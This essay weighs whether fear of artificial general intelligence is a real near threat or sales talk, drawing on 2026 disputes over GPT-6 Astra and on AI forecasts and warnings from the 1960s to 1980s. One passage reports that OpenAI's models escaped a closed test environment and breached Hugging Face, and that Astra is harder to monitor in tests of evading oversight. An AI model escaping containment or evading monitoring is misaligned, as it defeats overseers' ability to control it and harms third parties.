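# Is artificial general intelligence a real and near threat, or a fear promoted to sell preparation for it?

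## What is being claimed, and what would count as evidence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical machine that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive tasks. Several companies have said they intend to build one, according to METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do. Some scientists have predicted such machines since the 1960s, and some have warned that they could do catastrophic harm. Critics reply that the fear helps companies sell their products by making them sound powerful, and gives futurists, who make public forecasts about technology, something to write and lecture about.

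The dispute resumed in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". He added that this was not a marketing stunt. Serazio (2026), who teaches communication at Boston College, replied in a Fortune commentary, *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, that a warning can be both alarm and advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering trillion-dollar stock-market flotations, and he argues that investors putting in that much money want to hear that they are buying the most powerful technology in history. A technology that could end civilisation would fit that description. He thinks the warnings help the sale, "intentional or not", though he grants that the risks can be real.

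Big Technology, an industry newsletter, argued in September that the warnings are terrible marketing for the companies because they feed calls for hearings and for pauses on data centres just when OpenAI and Anthropic most need growth. It said the whistleblowers do benefit, since they can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at lobby groups, but that this does not invalidate what they say.

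Both pieces are opinion, and neither author measured whether talk of extinction sells anything. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials, and the themes he reports include entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency, neither of which is about extinction. The two writers disagree about who profits, but both allow that the danger may be real, so settling their dispute would not tell a reader whether to worry.

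### Whether AGI has arrived depends on the definition

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead defines it as a machine that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Following a standard psychological theory of human abilities, the paper splits cognition into ten domains, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, each worth ten points out of a hundred. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57.

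Another definition of AGI was partly financial. Microsoft's early investment in OpenAI came with a clause that would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology once AGI existed, so the two firms needed a test that lawyers could apply. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, their agreement added a financial condition to the Charter's wording: the systems had to generate returns of around $100 billion or more for early investors. In October 2025, according to Willison's (2026) *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the firms agreed that an independent expert panel would decide whether AGI had been reached. In April 2026 they announced terms that hold "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison reads as the end of the clause.

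OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Three days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted that AGI had arrived. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a co-author of the well-educated-adult definition, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". The advisory firm Forrester, which reports this exchange, gives its own view in the title *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

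The evidence does not show that Astra meets the Charter's definition of AGI. That definition requires autonomy and breadth across the economy, and Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* finds clearer progress in autonomy. Astra scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, up from 65.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol. It scored 41.4% on a test of automating whole workflows. The evidence on breadth is weaker: Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra ranked lower than its predecessor had on a test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations, run by the firm Artificial Analysis. The Charter also requires a comparison with the people who do the jobs, and none of these figures provides one.

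The well-educated-adult test is harder to pass with only a few brilliant results. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and remember them. A successor that also scored zero there could reach at most 90 points, however good its mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues have not published scores for any model after GPT-5, including Astra.

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its benchmark ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own written notes, and 99.9% when the testing software preserved its internal reasoning between requests. With its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer moves than the median human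 player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still declined to call it AGI because the games, unlike the real world, are closed and rule-bound.

OpenAI was losing money when The Decoder reported the $100 billion figure, and it did not expect an annual profit before 2029. A machine that did every job better than anyone would still have failed the test if it earned little because rivals sold the same thing cheaply.

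So Brockman considers the model AGI, the people who ran its most impressive test do not yet, and nobody has scored it on the most detailed scale. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, found the same pattern for the systems of 2024 and 2025. He tested the argument that current models are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks against rival families of definition. Only a definition based on performance on a chosen set of tasks could support that conclusion. He selected the definitions and did all the scoring himself, so his result is more an illustration than a measurement, but Astra's reception supports it.

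Some critics go further. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, argue that the definitions mostly suit the economic arrangements of whoever sets them, and the Microsoft clause supports that argument. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI "an irrelevant marketing term" days before Astra's launch, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. But specific dangers can be assessed even if the term is vague. People can find out whether a particular model can break into well-defended computer networks without deciding whether it is AGI.

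The gravest warnings depend on the idea of superintelligence, meaning a machine far more able than the best people in nearly every field. Hendrycks and colleagues set their bar for AGI at one well-educated individual, deliberately below the combined skills of all such individuals, so a machine could score 100 on their scale and still be far from superintelligent. Those who expect a quick passage from AGI to superintelligence usually appeal to an intelligence explosion, a supposed process in which machines improve machines, each round making the next faster or larger. Big Technology notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are both trying to build AI that improves itself, and that this remains a research goal. Even if AGI is here, it takes a further argument to show that extinction is near.

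### What kind of threat, and how soon

People who call AGI a threat may mean quite different things. One is misuse, in which somebody uses a capable system to do harm. OpenAI rates Astra as its first model at the "critical" level for cybersecurity. Fried explains that this means it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The Charter adds a political form of misuse, in which AI unduly concentrates power.

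Loss of control is different because nobody has to intend the harm. A system pursues a goal in ways its operators did not want, and they fail to notice or cannot stop it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also acknowledged that Astra is harder to monitor in tests of whether it can evade oversight.

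AI could cause economic upheaval without going rogue or being used by criminals, and some people look forward to that upheaval. Hanna and Bender quote the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who expects AI to "crash wages" and presents this as good news because goods would become almost free. The same forecast can serve as a warning to people who live on wages and as a sales pitch to others.

Misuse of AI or loss of control over it could each, in principle, lead to human extinction. The broader term "existential risk" also covers any equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Strong evidence for one of these threats is not necessarily strong evidence for another. A model breaking into a website is good evidence about computer security but much weaker evidence about human extinction.

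Someone who calls a threat "looming" is also making a claim about when it will arrive, and should give a date and a probability. Most warnings give only one or neither. Coxon gave a deadline, the end of the decade, but no probability, writing only "could". Serazio points to an open letter of March 2023 in which researchers and executives warned of "profound risks to society and humanity". The phrases he quotes give no date, so humanity's survival more than three years later does not refute them.

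Even a warning that gives a date and a probability is hard to test. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of human extinction by 2030 at 10%, another puts it at 0.1%, and a reader finds them equally credible. If humanity survives past the deadline, the reader's credence in the first forecaster should fall only from 50% to 47%, because both forecasters considered survival likely. Forecasts of intermediate steps, such as what a model will be able to do by a certain year, are much easier to check.

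Whether a threat is near also depends on how long preparation takes. A danger twelve years away is urgent if the safeguards take ten years to build, but not if they take one year.

### Four claims that come apart

The suspicion that AGI is a fear promoted for profit runs together four claims:

- Those who warn gain by warning.
- The warnings outrun the evidence.
- People issue the warnings because they pay.
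- AGI is not a near danger.

Different people hold different parts of this. Serazio asserts the gain and leaves the motive open. Big Technology denies that the companies gain and regards their employees' fears as earnest, yet calls the percentages that those employees attach to extinction guesswork and, for now, science fiction. Hanna and Bender say that AGI does not refer to any particular imminent technology, which is a claim about the world and would need defending even if every person who warned were a saint. (Some critics turn the complaint on their fellow critics too, and use Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a technology's inflated claims and so spreads them.)

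The claims about gain, exaggeration and motive can all be true even if AGI is a near danger. Suppose a founder seeking investment tells every audience that there is a one-in-two chance of catastrophe by 2035, when the evidence supports one in twenty. He profits from the claim, exaggerates the risk tenfold, and does it for the money, but a one-in-twenty chance of catastrophe is still a serious danger. His exaggeration is a reason to lower his estimate to what the evidence supports, which need not be close to zero.

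A warning can also be wrong when the person giving it has nothing to gain and doesn't exaggerate. A retired mathematician with nothing to sell might read the research carefully, give a warning no stronger than it supports, and lose friends over it. AGI could still turn out to be two centuries away, because reasonable readings of incomplete evidence are sometimes wrong.

### Why a speaker's interest still matters

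Rejecting a claim because of its source, without examining the reasons for it, is the genetic fallacy. Someone who offers "They only say that to raise money" as proof that AI is safe commits it. Coxon's defenders can make the opposite mistake of accepting a claim because its source is sincere. His assurance that the builders are in earnest answers the charge of bad faith, but it doesn't show that they are right, since sincere people have wrongly predicted the end of the world many times.

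Still, it would be foolish to ignore interests altogether, because much of this debate rests on testimony. Outsiders cannot inspect an unreleased model, so they have to take somebody's word for what it did, and then the reliability of the speaker is part of the evidence. A simple rule from probability theory shows how much it matters:

odds of danger after the warning = odds before × (chance of a warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of a warning if it is not)

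In an invented example, a listener starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 9. One expert would warn 80% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it were not, so his warning multiplies the odds by four and raises the listener's estimate to about 31%. Another expert, whose income depends on alarm, would warn 90% of the time in either case. Her warning multiplies the original odds by one, leaving the estimate at 10%. It is no evidence either way, and would be evidence of safety only if she were more likely to warn when there was no danger. Similarly, an investor's claim that AI is harmless is no evidence either way if he would make it whatever the facts.

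The discount applies only where we depend on someone's word. ARC Prize ran its own tests of Astra, so we don't have to trust OpenAI about those scores, but we do have to trust it about the error rates it publishes. Live Science reports that two Stanford researchers objected when OpenAI, after the launch, cut its published figure for how often Astra makes things up from 4.2% to 2.0%, and then changed it back. Aguilera Briones applies the same principle to definitions. He writes that a criterion from a party that profits from the verdict is "not thereby false", but its independence is compromised.

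The people who know most about unreleased models work for the companies that build them, so excluding everyone with a stake would be a mistake. It helps to ask whether a claim serves the interest of whoever makes it. OpenAI's admission that Astra is harder to monitor seems to go against its interest in selling an autonomous assistant, and so deserves more weight than its praise of the product. Serazio and Big Technology disagree about whether warnings of extinction also go against the companies' interest. That is a factual question, and the answer depends on how investors, customers and legislators act.

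| Kind of evidence | Claim it bears on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Investment, salaries, fees and book deals | Those who warn gain by it | True warnings can pay as well as false ones |
| Experiments and polls on audiences | Those who warn gain by it | The public may be moved by a warning, or unmoved, whatever the facts |
| Past forecasts scored against outcomes | The warnings outrun the evidence | A forecaster who was wrong before may be right now |
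| Conduct when a warning costs the speaker money or position | People warn because it pays | Sincere people can be mistaken |
| Theory, tests of current systems, incidents | AGI is not a near danger; the warnings outrun the evidence | The motives of those who warn |
| Surveys of experts | AGI is not a near danger | Respondents may share an interest or a blind spot |

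## Predictions and warnings in the 1960s

The claim that companies spread fear of AI to sell it does not fit the 1960s well. In 1960 a mathematics professor published a detailed warning about machines that learn, and an engineer at IBM, the leading computer maker, replied that there was nothing to fear. Researchers won military and foundation money for the possible uses of their machines rather than the possible dangers.

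### What the optimists forecast

Herbert Simon, of the Carnegie Institute of Technology, told an audience in 1957 that there were already "machines that think, that learn and that create". He said that "in a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He gave no date for this, but he made four narrower forecasts for the next ten years. A computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics found beautiful, and most theories in psychology would be computer programs or statements about programs. Dreyfus (1965) listed these forecasts in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* in order to check them. Burck (1964) reported in the Fortune article *Will the computer outwit man?* that Simon still stood by all his predictions with three years left.

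Simon's most quoted line, from 1960, is that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who read the early forecasts in context for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, points out that Simon immediately listed jobs in which people would keep a comparative advantage, including work in rough physical surroundings, some problem solving and some face-to-face services. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting human-level machine intelligence.

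The context seems to soften the forecast less than that. Comparative advantage does not require people to be better than machines at anything. If a machine can do the work of a hundred clerks but only two gardeners, it is more productive to put the machine in the office and leave the garden to a person, even though the machine is the better gardener. So Simon could expect people to stay employed and still mean what he said about machines' future abilities.

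Marvin Minsky of MIT was more guarded in 1961, when he said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". He was 33 at the time and died in 2016. Between 1961 and 1967, he told Burck that a computer might hold a reasonable conversation in ten years, or in five with hard work, but "if we loaf, we may never have it". Such a forecast is also an argument for funding, whether or not Minsky meant it as one. By 1967 he was writing that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

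Minsky probably did not make the boldest forecast attributed to him. In 1970 Brad Darrach quoted him in Life magazine as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in "from three to eight years", and one of incalculable powers some months after that. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, complained that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. Muehlhauser also points out errors in the article that anyone can check. Darrach misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed the robot could roam the moon for months when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky later said that he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy, who estimated four to four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser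 found of Minsky saying so is from 1981. The Life quotation shows that a mass magazine was willing to print such a forecast, but it is poor evidence that Minsky believed it.

These famous lines are also unrepresentative of the field. Most early AI papers made no forecast, and Muehlhauser suspects that researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, the largest group expected human-level machines to take more than fifty years.

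### Who paid, and for what

The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) describes who paid for early AI research. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth that gave the field its name, although one of the foundation's directors was sceptical. The Air Force and the Navy paid for most of Simon's work with Allen Newell. From 1962 the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, became the main funder. A computing project at MIT spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives.

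J. C. R. Licklider, who directed ARPA's early spending on AI, was not counting on a thinking machine by 1967, so Simon's ten-year promises do not explain this support. Licklider justified AI research to ARPA as a key to better command-and-control systems. His own forecast, published in 1960, was much vaguer than Simon's. He cited an Air Force study that expected machines to do militarily significant thinking on their own by 1980, which would leave about 15 years in which people and computers worked as partners, but he added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500".

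So ARPA funded the research because of its promise, but perhaps a more modest promise than the ones people now quote. The National Research Council says that the researchers' bold visions grew into "excessive claims" as they reached the public, but it doesn't say that those claims persuaded ARPA.

### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) set out the argument for an intelligence explosion. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime code-breaking, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design one better still. The first step follows from Good's definition, but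 the later ones assume that the improvements continue, which people still dispute.

The argument contains no dates. Good guessed those separately, and Muehlhauser has collected the guesses.

| Year of guess | What Good wrote | Dates implied |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2" | 1972 to 1989, centred on 1979 |
| 1962 | 1978 | 1978 |
| 1965 | "More probable than not" within the century | By the end of 2000 |
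| 1970 | "c. 1994 ± 10" | 1984 to 2004 |

In 1959 he estimated twenty years, within a factor of 1.5, which gives a range of about 13 to 30 years. He made this conditional on people building the machine within a hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. His target that year was only a "really useful artificial brain", though he expected an explosion once a machine was good enough to design its successor.

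Good supported the 1962 date with an argument from evolution. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years were spent in human form. He inferred that the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more, and a baby Newton only slightly more than an ordinary baby. He estimated the cost at about $500 million (10^8.7 dollars), give or take a factor of ten. The argument's weakness is that it uses evolutionary time to measure engineering difficulty, and what evolution did quickly is not necessarily easy to build.

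Between 1959 and 1970, the midpoint of Good's predicted range moved from 1979 to 1994. The expected wait therefore grew from 20 years to 24, although the later target was more ambitious. The last of his ranges ended in 2004. His record is a reason to distrust his dates, but it does not weaken the argument, which never depended on them.

Good presented all this mainly as a hope. He opened the paper, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He raised the danger as a condition in his best-known sentence, which is quoted in a later author's book on the e-book service Bookmate. The machine would be the last invention people need ever make, he wrote, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. According to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, he held research posts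 at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory. The blog flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* notes that he thanked a typist "of IDA", probably the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the American military, but her employer is weak evidence of who paid for the argument.

### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener of MIT had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) attacked the belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put in. His main example was a program that played checkers (draughts) on IBM's computers. It scored each possible move by a weighted list of features, such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move. Between games, it reviewed past games and changed the weights to fit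 the ones that had been won. After ten to twenty hours of this, it could beat its programmer, who knew the rule for changing the weights but could not foresee the weights or moves that would result.

Wiener saw two dangers in this. A machine may act so fast that people understand what it is doing only after the harm is done, just as a car may hit a wall before its driver can brake. It may also carry out its instructions too literally. If a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output, its owner may be bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener applied the same reasoning to nuclear war. Nobody could train a machine on real nuclear wars, because humanity would not survive enough of them, so the armed forces would have to train it on war games. If the scoring rules differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win on points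 by sacrificing the country's survival. Wiener wrote that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

In his 1960 paper, Wiener warned that people could lose control of machines even without AGI. He thought the brain would stay ahead at some level "for a long time at least", and he gave no dates. Because his warning didn't depend on AGI, it is harder to dismiss as hype about AGI.

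Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program, answered Wiener in Science that September. A machine "is not a genie" and "does not possess a will", he wrote, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He argued that any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these". This is a fair reply to Wiener's comparison of intelligent machines to clever slaves who come to dominate their masters. It does little to answer the bottle factory example, in which a machine without a will makes unsaleable bottles because of the kind of subsidiary intention that Samuel allowed for.

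Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In the same article, as Samuel (1983) recalled in *A.I. Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going*, he expected machines that could "outperform man in most forms of mental activity". He did not see them as a threat because people would first have to understand intelligence well enough to program it, and that understanding would keep them in charge. Burck reports that Samuel allowed one exception, a machine as complex as the brain, which might act independently. Samuel thought that anyone building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. In 1964 he predicted that by 1984 computers would learn from experience and converse freely, and he later admitted that he had "completely missed the mark".

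### Why IBM wanted to reassure people

The usual account of IBM's motive comes from Pamela McCorduck's history *Machines Who Think*, quoted at length in *Human Ambivalence Toward AI*, an article from National Chengchi University in Taiwan. According to McCorduck, stockholders asked the company's president, Thomas Watson Jr., why he was wasting money on games, and sales executives feared that the machines would prove "so psychologically threatening that customers would refuse to buy them". The executives therefore ran a hard-sell campaign that presented the computer as a "quick moron", able to do only what people told it to.

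Other evidence is consistent with this but does not prove it. The National Research Council reports that IBM's interest in AI cooled and that an internal report of about 1960 argued strongly against broad support for it, but the Council gives no reason for the report's position. Samuel recalled that IBM "did not take kindly" to an engineer playing checkers on company time. He ran many of his experiments between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. on new machines awaiting delivery. The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) observes that technologists were seldom heard from in the automation scare of those years, when the new machines came from staid corporations such as IBM. Burck wrote that commentators then worried most about unemployment. Office managers who feared for their jobs would have been reluctant to buy a machine that could think.

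But in 1954 IBM had helped stage a public demonstration of machine translation that earned headlines about a "robot brain", according to the technology publisher O'Reilly. A timeline by the software company Stottler Henke lists a 15-point overnight rise in IBM's stock on the news of Samuel's program, but gives no source for the figure. If that is right, investors liked clever machines even if customers didn't, so IBM had reason both to promote the idea of machine intelligence and to play it down.

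IBM plausibly had a commercial reason to play the danger down, but the evidence for this comes largely from one historian's account. The evidence that Samuel wrote for that reason is weaker still. Nothing in this record shows that IBM asked him to answer Wiener, and he kept saying the same thing after he left IBM. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981), by then at Stanford, described Wiener's later concern with automation as an "almost paranoid obsession". He said in the covering letter that he had found it very difficult to disagree with Wiener so much and still write a satisfactory review. He may simply have been defending an old position, but he appears to have believed what he wrote.

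Wiener had books to sell, and his article begins by recalling one of them, but his job as a professor did not depend on alarming people. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017) quotes his autobiography, in which he describes deciding to move from "the greatest secrecy" to "the greatest publicity" about the dangers of the new machines, and presents this as a moral duty.

### What Dreyfus got right

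Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, published his critique through RAND, the think tank that the Air Force had set up. The Air Force had also paid for Simon and Newell's early work through RAND, so the same institution supported the optimists and their sharpest critic. (It printed a disclaimer on his paper.)

Dreyfus found that work on game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition had followed the same pattern of early, dramatic success and then sudden difficulty. Simon and Newell had announced a chess program in 1958. In October 1960 it lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice, and in 1965, two years before Simon's forecast was due, Dreyfus could find no program that played even decent amateur chess. A leading scientist had praised a geometry program for a proof that the greatest mathematicians had supposedly missed for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus,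 around AD 300. The program's author had wrongly predicted in 1960 that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years.

Dreyfus also explained why early success was misleading. The programs worked by searching through possibilities, using rules of thumb to skip the unpromising ones. If a chess player has about thirty legal moves at each turn, looking six turns ahead means 729 million sequences, and looking eight turns ahead means about 656 billion. A method that works on a small problem can therefore be useless on a slightly larger one. Dreyfus argued that people avoid this problem using abilities the programs lacked. In his account, people notice what matters at the edge of attention without checking every option (he called this "fringe consciousness"), distinguish the essential from the accidental, and tolerate ambiguity until the context settles it.

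Muehlhauser expected Dreyfus's paper to be poor but concluded that it was largely correct, "for roughly the right reasons". Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had similarly suggested in 1961 that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different type of computer. But Dreyfus went too far when he wrote that progress on the harder kinds of intelligence must await "computers of an entirely different sort" from digital ones, since today's AI models run on digital computers. Muehlhauser takes Dreyfus to mean digital computers programmed with the methods of the 1960s, and on that reading Dreyfus was right.

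Dreyfus's paper also weakens part of Wiener's case. Wiener told philosophers in 1959 that chess machines could match the textbook moves of a master game into the middle game, a statement Dreyfus blamed on Simon and Newell's claims. Wiener also wrote in Science that the machines played a respectable amateur game. If Dreyfus was right about the first statement, Wiener had believed the promoters' claims while warning about the machines, an early case of what Vinsel calls criti-hype. Wiener's checkers example still holds, since even Dreyfus granted that Samuel's program had beaten a former Connecticut champion.

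Dreyfus accused the optimists of keeping silent while their chess program lost its games. He compared the output of confusion about chess to a mythical beast that gives off the fog it needs to breathe. His accusation resembles the claim that fear of artificial general intelligence is marketing, except that it concerns the selling of promise rather than fear. Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, took this as an accusation of dishonesty. In a chapter of his reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, entitled "Liars?", he considers whether Simon hid the difficulties.

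### How the money stopped

Machine translation was the most expensive failure. The 1954 demonstration used only 49 selected sentences, and the researchers who followed it made quick progress on the easy part, a mechanical dictionary. Dreyfus estimated that five government agencies spent about $16 million on machine translation over the next ten years. The linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel said the work went wrong because researchers had solved many problems quickly and wrongly assumed that the few left were no harder. In 1966 an advisory committee found that there had been "no machine translation of general scientific text", and that none was in immediate prospect. The US government then cancelled its funding for translation research, according to the textbook history that Muehlhauser quotes.

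In 1973 the British mathematician Sir James Lighthill reviewed AI research in the United Kingdom. According to the encyclopaedia article *AI winter*, he judged that the field had utterly failed to meet its "grandiose objectives". He thought the combinatorial explosion, the same growth in possibilities that had defeated the chess programs, would confine many of AI's best methods to toy problems. Researchers contested the report in a BBC television debate that year, but the British government used it as the basis for ending support for AI at all but two universities.

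Both governments cut funding because the promises had failed, not because they feared the machines, and they didn't need to decide whether Wiener had been right. Some historians date the first "AI winter", a fall in funding and interest after disappointment, from about 1973. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson instead remembered "boomtimes" starting in about 1975, because the prospect of important applications had kept overall funding up.

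## The 1980s boom and the futurists who followed it

After 1975, expert systems increasingly kept AI funding up. These programs use hand-written rules to copy a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. They spread through large companies in the early 1980s, and governments in Japan, Britain and the United States launched projects to build more ambitious systems. The best-known warning of the boom was that Japan would build them first. People who expected machines to match or replace humanity mostly worked outside the boom, and few of them made a living by promoting fear of AI.

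### What an expert system did

The Computer History Museum's *Expert Systems* (1985) explains that programmers talked to human experts and wrote down their reasoning as hundreds or thousands of IF-THEN rules. An invented system for a garage might contain these:

- IF the engine will not turn AND the headlights are dim, THEN the battery is flat.
- IF the battery is flat AND it is more than five years old, THEN replace it.
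- IF the battery is flat AND it is five years old or less, THEN recharge it.

Suppose a mechanic types in that the engine will not turn, the headlights are dim and the battery is six years old. The first rule matches, so the program adds "the battery is flat" to its list of facts. The second rule now matches, and the program recommends a new battery.

R1, which John McDermott (1980) described in *R1*, was the system that made the method famous. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let customers choose the parts of its VAX-11/780 computer, and a typical machine had about 90. Orders often lacked something the computer needed. R1, which McDermott wrote at Carnegie Mellon University, added the missing parts and drew diagrams for the technician who assembled the machine. One of its rules, slightly simplified, was that if a disk drive with two ports has no controller, and two controllers of the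 right type are free, the program should assign the drive to both.

By June 1980 R1 had 772 rules and descriptions of 420 components. About three rules could follow each rule, and a typical order took around a thousand steps, so a program that tried every sequence would never have finished. The chess programs of the 1960s had failed because of the same growth in possibilities. R1 avoided the problem because DEC's specialists knew their own computers well enough to specify the right step almost every time.

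In late 1979, six experts spent one to two hours checking R1's work on each of 50 orders. They found 12 errors in its knowledge, and after McDermott corrected the rules, R1 got all the orders right. This is weak evidence that R1 could handle new orders, because he had corrected the rules to fit these 50. But DEC then began using the program regularly, and it configured more than 500 orders in the first half of 1980.

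It is unclear exactly how much R1 saved DEC. Muehlhauser quotes a textbook's estimate of $40 million a year by 1986, Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* gives $25 million a year, and another common account gives $40 million as the total over six years. DEC had 40 expert systems in use by 1988, so it evidently thought the method worked.

The program saved money, but it was expensive to maintain. According to Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, it had about 750 rules when DEC's engineers took it over and called it XCON, and none of them knew the language it was written in. They needed about a year, and a lot of help from the university, to run it themselves. By then it had about 1,000 rules, and it later grew to 2,500. Polit, who worked at DEC, thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. Experts keep learning, and somebody has to add what they learn to the rules.

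Expert systems were also brittle, meaning they could fail badly on cases their authors had not foreseen. If a driver with a six-year-old battery had left his headlights on all night, the garage program would still tell him to replace the battery, because nobody had written a rule about headlights. A mechanic would probably ask whether he had left them on. Programmers could add that rule, but there would always be another case they had missed, and each new rule might conflict with the old ones.

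Programs that reasoned from general principles and common sense might have coped better. But Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) judged in *Expert Systems* that such programs were usually too slow for large practical problems, and reported that only researchers used them.

### Who was promising human-level machines

Muehlhauser concludes that the hype of the early 1980s was mainly about narrow commercial programs like R1, not human-level AI. He partly relies on a collection of 65 published forecasts of human-level AI, only three of which date from between 1971 and 1992. The roboticist Hans Moravec made two and the AI scientist David Waltz made the third. Both men extrapolated the growth of computer power until it matched an estimate for the human brain, and their reasoning had little to do with expert systems. Muehlhauser acknowledges that the collection is incomplete, since he found several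 forecasts missing from it.

Two articles in Fortune magazine offer a check. Most of the first, published in 1982, was about the difficulty of getting even simple programs to work, and it predicted many more years of work before computer thought rose above "the idiot level", although it opened by comparing genuine machine intelligence to the Industrial Revolution and asking whether researchers were "on the threshold of a breakthrough". Patrick Winston of MIT told the magazine that when money had been hard to get, researchers had become "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration".

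In 1984 the same writer called expert systems the biggest technology craze since genetic engineering. He thought they would do better than human experts in very few jobs and had no better claim to be called intelligent than many ordinary programs. The two articles support Muehlhauser, although he chose the extracts.

Other evidence from 1984 fits his conclusion less well. A reporter for the Alicia Patterson Foundation, which supports journalists, visited that year's convention of American AI researchers and found a brochure advertising an expert-system product with the line "We've built a better brain". Scientists at the convention were discussing small advances. Hardly anyone was publishing dates for human-level AI, but some vendors used the language of general intelligence to sell programs that lacked it.

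### Japan as the threat

In October 1981 the Japanese government announced a ten-year project to build a "Fifth Generation" of computers that could converse, understand pictures, learn and make decisions. The government planned to spend about $450 million and expected industry to match or double that. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist and a leading developer of expert systems, and the science writer Pamela McCorduck wrote a book about the project in 1983. In a magazine version, *The fifth generation* (Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1984), they wrote that Japan had a plan to dominate the world's information business while the United States "has no such plan". They thought Americans were remarkably indifferent to the danger.

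In August 1982 they had visited the project's new institute in Tokyo, where they found forty researchers at long tables with a couple of Apple IIs, two or three minicomputers and four terminals connected to a larger machine. They admitted that most American graduate students would have looked down on this equipment. Their case rested instead on Japan's determination and passion for knowledge, which are harder to measure.

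Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote a very hostile review of the book in The New York Review of Books. He reported that it recommended an American project on the scale of the moon landings, and that it threatened readers with "the end, the wimpish end, of the American century". The book promised compelling reasons for the project besides defence, but he found none in the next forty pages. He also pointed out that Feigenbaum had co-founded two AI software companies. These were Teknowledge and IntelliGenetics (later IntelliCorp), which both sold tools for building expert systems.

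A national programme would have increased demand for what these companies sold, so Feigenbaum stood to gain from his warning, but that doesn't show he gave it for that reason. He had been working on expert systems since 1965, long before he had a company, and may simply have believed in them. Still, he was calling for far more spending on his own speciality, so his word alone deserves somewhat less weight.

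All three governments spent heavily.

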